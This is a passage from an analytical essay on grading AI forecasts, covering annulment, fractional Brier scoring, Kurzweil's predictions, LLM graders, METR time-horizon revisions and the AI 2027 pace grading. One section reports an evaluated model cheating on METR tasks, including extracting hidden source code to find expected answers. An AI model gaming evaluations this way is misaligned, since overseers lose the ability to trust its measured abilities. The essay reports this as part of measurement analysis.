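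Disputes over AI milestones usually start when a company announces something impressive that may not meet the criteria. If the criteria are strict, many of these announcements will narrowly miss them, and annulling the disputed questions removes failures from the records of people who expected fast progress. For example, the creator of the Manifold question about publicly accessible models at the 2025 Olympiad defended his "no" resolution. Annulling the question would have spared the people who bet on "yes" a loss.

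Annulment also changes the best forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, and sees a 50% chance that the organisers will annul the question if the event doesn't happen. She then expects a 60% chance of "yes", a 20% chance of "no" and a 20% chance of no score. Her best answer is 0.6/0.8 = 75%, because only settled questions are scored. The possibility of annulment also gives anyone who is about to lose a reason to argue that the question was ambiguous.

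The prediction market Augur lets people trade on "invalid" as a third outcome. This lets traders profit from foreseeing a dispute, but it does not settle the dispute.

### The arithmetic of partial credit

*Fractional resolution* keeps the unclear question and settles it at r, the judges' credence that the event happened. Suppose a company claims a milestone but publishes only part of the evidence, and the judges think the claim is 70% likely to be true. A forecaster who said p has a Brier score of (1 − p)² if the event happened and p² if it did not. Weighting the two by the judges' credence gives her expected score:

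r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = p² − 2rp + r = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the judges' credence r in place of the forecaster's belief. Only (p − r)² depends on her forecast p. The other term, r(1 − r), comes from the judges' uncertainty and is the same for everyone who answered the question. When r = 0.7, it is 0.21.

| Forecast | (p − r)² | Expected Brier score | Brier if judges must choose and say "yes" | Brier if they say "no" |
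|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

Fractional resolution ranks the 70% forecast first in this group, but that forecast cannot come first if the judges must answer "yes" or "no". Suppose they say "yes" in 70% of such cases. The 90% forecast then beats the 70% forecast in seven cases out of ten, even though its average score is worse by 0.04. The gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.18 per question, so a rater would need about 84 such questions before the average gap reached two standard errors. With fractional resolution, the rater sees the difference on every question.

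The rater can report either the whole expected score or only (p − r)², because both rank forecasters the same way on any one question. Neither should be used to compare people who answered different questions. The full score adds r(1 − r) for each question, which makes someone who answered many unclear questions look worse. Using only (p − r)² can make the same person look unusually good, because a moderate forecast on an unclear question can score close to zero.

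The log score also splits into a part that depends on the forecast and a fixed part, which is 0.61 for r = 0.7. It is risky here because a forecaster who said 100% gets an infinitely bad score if the judges have even 1% doubt.

The judges must also agree on whether r measures the share of judges who say the event happened, a judge's credence that it happened, or the share of conditions met. If seven of ten judges are certain that the event happened and three are certain that it did not, the vote is 70%, but no judge has a credence of 0.7. A forecaster who is sure that a system will meet exactly seven of ten conditions should answer 70% if the organisers give credit for each condition, and 0% if the question requires all ten. A reader who took her 70% as the probability of meeting all ten would be badly misled.

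A judge's credence is easier to influence than a yes-or-no verdict. A judge who would never change "no" to "yes" might move from 0.6 to 0.7 after a few angry messages. A judge who habitually answers 0.5 to avoid trouble rewards everyone who hedged. Settling unclear markets at the last traded price, as some people suggest, would let traders who own "yes" shares raise their payout by bidding up the price just before trading stops.

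A fixed formula is harder to manipulate. If rain stops a baseball game in the seventh inning, for example, the organisers could set r to the share of past games won by teams with the same lead. AI milestones rarely have enough past cases for this.

### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

In his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the technology he expected in 2009, 2019 and later. His report *How My Predictions Are Faring* reviewed all 147 predictions he counted for 2009. He judged 115 correct and another 12 essentially correct, meaning they were off by a year or two. Together, these gave him a success rate of 86%.

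Dan Luu quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeating this figure as fact. Neither Diamandis nor Kurzweil was a disinterested judge. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the two men had founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

Stuart Armstrong organised an independent check, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), in which volunteers rated 172 statements from the book on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". According to his account of the method, 18 people volunteered and nine produced ratings, each working through the statements in a different random order. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, could choose which statements to rate. He counts 204 ratings from this group, covering all but one statement. In 2020 he repeated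 the exercise with 34 raters and 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. The results in the last row come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | – | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
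| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(Kurzweil used different categories, and the last row exceeds 100% because of rounding.)

Part of the gap could come from how Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions. If Kurzweil counted a failed paragraph as one wrong prediction and Armstrong split it into four statements, Armstrong would find more failures. But Armstrong's list has 172 items, only 25 more than Kurzweil's. Even if every extra item was a failure, and the lists otherwise matched, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the longer list. Strictness about dates doesn't explain the gap either, because Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, to 2011.

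The main cause was probably vague wording. One reader of Armstrong's results said that Kurzweil seemed to call a technology "common" if people could buy it, regardless of its price or how few people had bought it. The two groups of volunteers also differed by 12 points. The Youtopia group's lower figure can't be the result of choosing harder statements, since the group rated nearly all of them.

The 2020 raters disagreed moderately. The average standard deviation of their ratings for a statement was 0.97. It would have been 1.4 if the ratings had been spread evenly over the five categories, and 2 if half had been "true" and half "false". The raters were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* shows that Armstrong told them to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19. The instruction mattered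 for Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which arguably became true only in 2020, because of the pandemic.

Even with perfect agreement about them, the percentages would not measure Kurzweil's skill, because Armstrong told the raters to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was. "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. One volunteer recalled marking the statement that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel as false, and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. Kurzweil got one out of two for the pair, even though the interesting prediction was wrong.

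### Stricter ways to grade oneself

The roboticist Rodney Brooks left himself less room for such choices. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. A year later, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began his annual reviews of them. Each prediction is dated "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, within a window between two dates, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before the end of 2049. Each also has its own row, so he cannot merge two failures into one, and he keeps the original dates, so he cannot quietly move a deadline. He adds dated comments and colors a prediction once he can determine whether it was correct.

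The form of his predictions affects which results come first. His "by" predictions can succeed early but fail only at the deadline, like the yes-or-no questions in a tournament, while the reverse is true of "no earlier than" and "not in my lifetime". A yearly count of hits and misses therefore depends on how many predictions of each form he made, as well as on how well he foresaw events. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute his Brier score without inventing them.

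In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) scored his probability forecasts and reported a Brier score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. He had given a 70% probability to "impressive transfer learning", the ability to use what a system learned on one task for another. He judged this forecast under-specified, consulted experts and marked it false. He also marked false a mildly ambiguous 70% forecast about the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and he did not split another forecast into parts because doing so would have helped his score. Each 70% forecast he marked false received a penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.09 if he had marked it true and 0.29 if he had counted it as half true and half false.

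He also left out a forecast that depended on the one about transfer learning. It gave a 60% chance that a particular technique would contribute to the result. Leaving it out is fair if he meant a 60% chance given that the result occurred. If he meant 60% overall, the forecast was wrong and should have received a penalty of 0.36.

### Two graders of the 2016 survey

In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. Alexander's table of the same milestones, published that June, lists 11 as reached. They differ only on whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore had found teachers who gave ChatGPT's essays poor marks. He later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot passed, but kept his verdict because he considered the chatbot too late for his February cutoff. Under Levermore's method, reversing that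 verdict would worsen the experts' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Agreement on 31 of 32 milestones exaggerates how consistently people grade such a list, because the two had compared notes. Before that, they disagreed on at least five:

- StarCraft was one of the two verdicts that Levermore changed, after Alexander pointed out that AI had not beaten the very best players.
- The other was an AI explaining its moves in a game.
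- Alexander had doubted that AI could transcribe speech well enough, but he had misremembered the question, which required only the level of a typical person.
- On translation he gave way, though he remained unsure.
- The essay was the fifth.

They therefore initially agreed on at most 27 of 32 (84%), and most of their disagreements were about standards and evidence rather than dates.

Both graders also counted only public achievements, which may have been too strict because the survey had asked what was feasible. Levermore's rough guess was a 40% to 50% chance that laboratories would have reached two of four further milestones, including Angry Birds and folding laundry, if they had started trying a year earlier. Comparing the two graders' results cannot reveal errors caused by a rule they shared.

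### Language models as graders

In the study by Bosse and colleagues, a professional forecaster needed an average of 13 minutes to settle a question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, the study's 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

The researchers therefore had language models decide the outcomes. Language models had also written the questions, which had deadlines before the end of 2025. In January 2026, three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. When they did not all agree, which happened on 131 questions, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the final decision. Opus chose the Gemini majority's answer in 74% of the cases that had a majority.

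The forecaster checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and the system had missed two of the three questions that should have been annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Across the full set, the system annulled five questions. Without Opus it would have annulled none, because Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

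The agents had most trouble with databases that require filling in a form, and with obscure events that had not happened. A lack of news reports is enough to show that the US did not attack Greenland, but not that the US Treasury added fewer than five names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong. Copies of the same agent also make a weak panel. Two copies with identical instructions disagreed on only 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed copy on 100 or more.

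Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulment, which they consider better than the 8% on Metaculus. Their 95% range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates may not differ. The questions were mainly about politics, economics, courts and sport, and the models had rejected any that looked ambiguous. Questions about whether AI has reached a disputed milestone would probably produce more errors, especially from a grader that rarely annuls questions.

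A small rate of grading errors can badly distort the scores of forecasts of unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 events happening by an early deadline, and a grader flips 2% of the answers at random. About 10 events happen, but the grader reports about 30, so her forecasts look three times too low. Nearly all the errors are false yeses, so a person could find them by checking only the 30 yes answers, which would take about six and a half hours.

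## When the benchmark behind a forecast is changed

A benchmark's owners may change or abandon it while forecasts of its scores are still open. A forecast score may then no longer refer to the same test, a problem that careful wording and a fair judge can't fully prevent.

### Two time horizons for one model

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calls a chart published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the most famous in AI. It shows each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates the human time for each task, has the model attempt it several times and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR first estimated this horizon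 at 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). Many of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. On the new suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. If a forecasting question had asked whether this model would reach five hours, the answer would be "no" on the old suite and "yes" on the new one.

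Other models' horizons changed by very different amounts.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Changing the benchmark can affect whether a forecast is right even if it predicts growth instead of a level. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 2.1 times on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one, so a forecast that it would double was right on the old suite and wrong on the new one. From the GPT-4 version to Opus 4.5, the revision instead raised the growth from 34 times to 89 times.

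METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the old tasks alone, this lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270 minutes and raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. METR attributes most of the overall changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

A revision like this is easily mistaken for news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new suite, contrasts METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months with growth of about ten times a year, and treats the current rate as suggestive of short timelines to AGI. Most of that contrast comes from comparing different periods, and only some of it from the new tasks. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to 2025, and it stayed at 196 days when METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for the earliest models. For models since 2024, the doubling time was already 109 days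 on the old suite, which is growth of about ten times a year, and the revision shortened it to 89 days.

### A correction to the scoring code

METR models the chance that an AI completes a task of human length t as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). Until March 3, 2026, the fitting code included a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too flat. As METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also generally raised 80% horizons. One correction could therefore make a forecast of the 50% horizon look too high and a forecast of the 80% horizon look too low.

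METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on February 20, eleven days before the fix. A question that closed in between would have used a number that METR soon replaced.

The corrected figures also depend on choices that have no obvious right answer. The table shows how Opus 4.6's horizons change when METR analyses its results in different ways. The figures marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes that METR reports.

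| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method after the fix | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Excluding tasks available to the public | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |

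In the second row, giving the model extra successes surprisingly lowers its 50% horizon by three hours. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point toward longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 50% horizon is shorter. METR found that using the same steepness for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Switching to that method would be defensible, but it would lower the 50% horizon by about 30% and raise the 80% horizon by more than a third without any change in the model.

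### Faulty problems and a discredited test

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems, down from 50.

Forecasts from 2025 referred to the original version of the benchmark. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a score of 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90% on the first three tiers. If more than 10% of the official answers to those problems were wrong, even a perfect mathematician could not have scored 90% on the original version, but could have on a fully corrected one. A forecaster who suspected such errors might sensibly have given a lower number.

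Some forecasts would have been too low even without the correction. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 before the benchmark was corrected. By September, AI had scored 94% on the corrected version. Suppose the official answers to all the faulty problems, 42% of the original benchmark, were wrong, and that the system would have solved 94% of the sound problems. It would still have scored about 55% on the original, well above 32%.

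SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was harder to fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. In September, Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

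The audit also casts doubt on an older comparison. In Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, the median for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the result was 80.9%. This miss is weak evidence that the forecasters overestimated AI's ability to write code, though they may still have been wrong about the score. Of the 138 audited problems, 82 (59.4%) had faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would have scored only 83.6% on the benchmark's 500 problems. The real limit was probably higher, since a faulty test may accept some correct solutions, and prior exposure to the problems could have raised the models' scores.

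Abandoning a test also affects forecasts that are still open. If companies stop reporting results on it, the best published score stays where it was even as AI improves. A question about whether that score will pass 95% by the end of 2027 could resolve "no" because nobody ran the test. Forecasters who expected fast progress would be scored as wrong, even though the question no longer measured progress.

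### When the score reaches the top of the test

METR's new suite became too easy almost immediately, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report. METR had timed humans on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could already solve some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show the limit of its ability.

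In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. A rater should treat "at least 16 hours" as a lower bound. It counts against a forecast of 8 hours, but doesn't show whether a forecast of 20 hours or one of 60 was closer. She can score both by the probability they gave to values above the bound, just as she would score a forecast of when an event will happen if it hasn't happened by the judging date.

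A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon, so it reaches this limit later. Mythos's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, a length for which METR has more tasks. That makes the 80% horizon a better target for near-term forecasts, although the table for Opus 4.6 shows how much it still depends on the shape of the curve.

### Scores that depend on the setup

Sometimes a single evaluation produces several results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

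| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

A question about whether the model's horizon exceeded 24 hours would have an answer only if it specified a method. METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours, but METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The high figures are also beyond the range in which the suite is reliable, so a rater who preferred one would have to treat it as a lower bound at best.

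Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar game-like environments, depend on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance that some model would score above 90% by the end of 2026. Her Brier score would be 0.09 based on the first result and 0.49 based on the second.

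The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the appropriate one for measuring how much models have improved since earlier tests with the same software. To judge whether any AI system can do the task at all, the best setup's score is more useful, provided that the setup follows the rules. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is not a measure of progress, because the foundation published both scores on the same day.

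### The panel's forecast for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 depends on a measurement with most of these problems. When its survey opened on April 20, the best reading was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public.

The median expert and superforecaster forecasts were slightly below METR's long-run trend. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so the same doubling times roughly apply to both. With 255 days left in the year, the 1.5-hour horizon would reach 3.7 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 196 days, as in the long-run trend. It would reach 5.8 hours if it doubled every 131 days, the pace METR measured for models since 2023.

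On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published the reading of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. It was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two medians. People who answered after that could have known the result, so a rater needs the time of each answer to avoid mistaking that knowledge for foresight.

A correction to the benchmark could lower a record like this, which normally can only rise, so the public's median is not yet certain to be too low. The reading is only six minutes above three hours, and a downward revision of just over 3% would bring it down to that level. An upward revision could be much larger. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the Mythos reading rose by as much, it would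 be between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, above all three medians. The same analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the question's details separately from its summary of the results. The summary specifies METR's benchmark, the 80% success rate and the end-of-2026 deadline. Because the question is about the longest time horizon, one strong model is enough to determine the answer. Whoever resolves the question also has to know which task suite and date to use, and how to treat models that METR has not measured.

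The choice of suite became a practical problem in November, six weeks before the end of the year, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The panel made its forecasts when METR's suite consisted mainly of self-contained software tasks that a computer could check. A horizon that included the new tasks might be a better guide to AI's usefulness in research, but it would not be the quantity the panel forecast. Unless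 the criteria require a different suite, the January suite is the fairest basis for the score.

The choice of date can matter just as much. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but METR did not add it to its page until February 4, 2026. In Lee's figures, GPT-5.2 has a 50% horizon of about six hours, compared with 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, the highest reading published by the end of 2025. The answer to a question about "the end of 2025" would therefore depend on whether it counted readings published by then or models released by then. The same problem could arise with a model released this December.

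METR may never measure some models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. As of mid-August 2026, Mythos was still the last model added, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. An unmeasured model may therefore have a longer time horizon than the highest one published.

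These difficulties will be worse for another question in the same survey, about when an AI will first have an 80% horizon of at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. METR first published its horizons in March 2025 and had changed the tasks twice by November 2026, so the tasks may change several more times before a forecast for 2030 can be judged.

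The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems, shows that the part of a benchmark people use may also matter. The median forecast was 14%, and AI has reached 33% on one problem set. The forecast was much too low if the question was about that set, but if it was about an average over several sets, the 33% score alone isn't enough to judge the forecast. With two equally large sets, for instance, scores of 33% and 5% would average 19%.

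### Rules to set before the result

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of a quarter's economic output within weeks, then revise it for years. Economists who score forecasts therefore specify whether they are using the first release or a later figure, and they keep copies of the data as it stood on past dates. A forecasting question about AI can likewise specify the version of the benchmark and the date on which the result is read. For example, it could ask for "the highest 80% horizon on METR's January 2026 suite, among models released by December 31, 2026, as METR's page shows it on March 1, 2027, with cheating attempts counted as failures". The two months between the dates give METR time to test models released late in the year. The question also needs a fallback in case METR stops using that suite, such as the last figure it published.

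The organisers should keep a record of what they showed forecasters. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours would involve generative AI by 2030, and gave forecasters a current figure of 2%. That figure came from an early version of a paper, and a later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%, which is nine times the first figure but 4.4 times the second. A forecaster who answered 18% because she expected use to grow ninefold might have answered 37% had she seen the later figure. The rater should still score the 18% she gave, but the 2% starting figure could be part of the reason for a large miss.

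When both versions of a benchmark have results, a rater can score the forecasts on each. Suppose one person predicted 300 minutes for Opus 4.5 and another predicted 330. The 300-minute forecast was closer on the old suite, missing by 11 minutes rather than 41, but the 330-minute forecast was closer on the new one, missing by 10 minutes rather than 20. METR's 95% interval on the new suite ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so neither result is a good reason to prefer one forecaster. If one forecaster does much better on both versions, at least the change of benchmark cannot explain her lead.

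This works only if someone runs the same models on both versions. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on its first suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Organisers of long-running questions could ask a benchmark's owners to keep the old version working and to test a few new models on it after each revision.

Converting an old forecast to the new scale is riskier, because the rater can choose a conversion that suits her. Suppose someone forecast 300 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. Multiplying by the ratio of GPT-5's new estimate to its old one gives 465 minutes, far above the actual 320. Using the ratio for Opus 4.5 itself gives 332, which makes the forecast look excellent, but that conversion relies on the result the forecast was meant to predict. A fair rule would use only models that METR had already measured when the person made the forecast,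 and would specify in advance how to average their ratios.

Even a conversion rule fixed in advance can be inaccurate if a single multiplier does not suit the whole scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A conversion based on models with short horizons could therefore be inaccurate for models with long ones. If no suitable rule existed before the result, the rater should score the forecast on its original scale or report that she cannot score it.

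## Measuring how fast reality follows a predicted path

A scenario contains many connected predictions on one timeline, so a rater can ask how far along that timeline the world is. If events predicted for June happen in October, the scenario's dates are wrong, but it may still be right about the order of events and how one leads to the next.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It tells a story with specific dates about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain, with a panel of forecasts alongside the text. In the story, AI gets steadily better at programming through 2026 and can do all of it by early 2027. It then speeds up its own development so much that, about a year later, it far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task. *AI 2027* calls the period from full coding automation to this superintelligence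 the takeoff.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe a method in which forecasters write down a concrete path, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it or a completely different one. If events are roughly following it, the forecasters estimate how fast reality is moving along the path and adjust their expectations for the rest of it accordingly.

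### Dividing predicted time by elapsed time

The result is a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if reality moves exactly as fast as predicted and 0.5 if it moves half as fast. In symbols,

m = (s − t₀)/(t − t₀),

where t₀ is the date the path starts, t is the date of the measurement, and s is the date by which the path had predicted the level that reality has reached at t.

For example, AI 2027 predicted that a company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April, and $500 billion in October. Growth that was predicted to take two months took six, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

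Lifland gave the valuation score as 44% in a comment on the AI blog Second Thoughts. The difference could come from how the months are counted. The end of June is three months after the start of April, and late October is about 6.8 months after it, which gives a ratio of 0.44.

The score also depends heavily on the judging date, because a private company's valuation changes mainly when it sells shares. If OpenAI's latest valuation was still $300 billion in September, the multiplier was zero that month. If it was still $500 billion in December, the multiplier had fallen from 0.33 to 0.25. A few months later, Lifland considered valuations about on trend, since they were close to the scenario's figure of $1 trillion for April 2026. This is another reason to fix the judging date in advance.

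If a scenario gives only a starting level and a later one, the rater also has to choose the shape of the path between them. Suppose a scenario predicts that a time horizon will grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, and after a year the horizon is 4 hours. If the path is exponential, two of the four predicted doublings have happened, so the multiplier is 0.5. If the path is a straight line, the horizon has grown by 3 of the predicted 15 hours, so the multiplier is 0.2.

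### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 using a cutoff at the end of that year. They concluded that the quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Item | Predicted | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
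| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon | Two different paths | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | – | – | 0.17 |
| Computing power | – | – | Mostly on pace |

On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the best model had gained only 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, though the benchmark's faulty tests may explain some of the shortfall. How accurate a scenario looks also depends on the benchmark it uses. In the survey of 2025 forecasts reported by Epoch AI, the median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, so a scenario that had used Cybench might well have looked too cautious.

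Revenue is the clearest success. Lifland said the average of the revenue and valuation scores was 80%. If that is a simple average and the valuation score was 44%, the revenue score was about 116%.

One large uncertainty in the computing-power results is whether any leading company had completed a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that none had, but companies disclose too little for them to rule it out.

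The 65% also depends on how the scores are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66%. Over the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and if those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

They preferred the category averages because most of their uncertainty is about how capable an AI will be for a given amount of computing power. That is a good reason not to let computing power make up nearly half the score. The weights are still a judgment, so a forecaster should publish them with the scenario so that nobody can choose them to suit the results.

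### One time horizon on two paths

The time-horizon item has two scores because AI 2027 had two predicted paths for it. The first is a central trajectory among those in the authors' April 2025 forecasting model that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. After adjusting for METR's revised task suite, the 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace predicted by that trajectory. The second is the curve the authors originally published in a graph, which contained an error. The time horizon was moving at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve.

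The two scores compare the same AI systems with different predicted paths. After nine months, the horizon had reached the level that one path predicted for 9.4 months and the other for 5.9 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that a path from their newer model would have given a score in between.

A rater should use 1.04 to judge whether the model worked and 0.66 to judge the forecast that readers got from the published graph. She should report both, because reporting only the corrected path would let the forecasters repair their prediction after part of the outcome is known.

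The predictions for the end of 2026 are even further apart. The old model's central trajectory has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. A path that the authors built by hand in their newer model, also meant to run at AI 2027's speed, has a horizon of about a working year, or 2,000 hours, which is about 17 times as long. "The pace of AI 2027" therefore has no single meaning for time horizons, and graders will have to say which path they are using.

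### When the starting point was wrong

The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI software research. In the scenario, AI makes this research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and 1.9 times by the end of that year. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the graders had to estimate it.

The 17% became the main point of dispute. The blogger behind Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the whole takeoff depends on AI accelerating its own development. He thought the 65% mainly reflected things less directly related to AI's real-world abilities, such as benchmark scores and data centres. He first took the 17% to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of the predicted amount.

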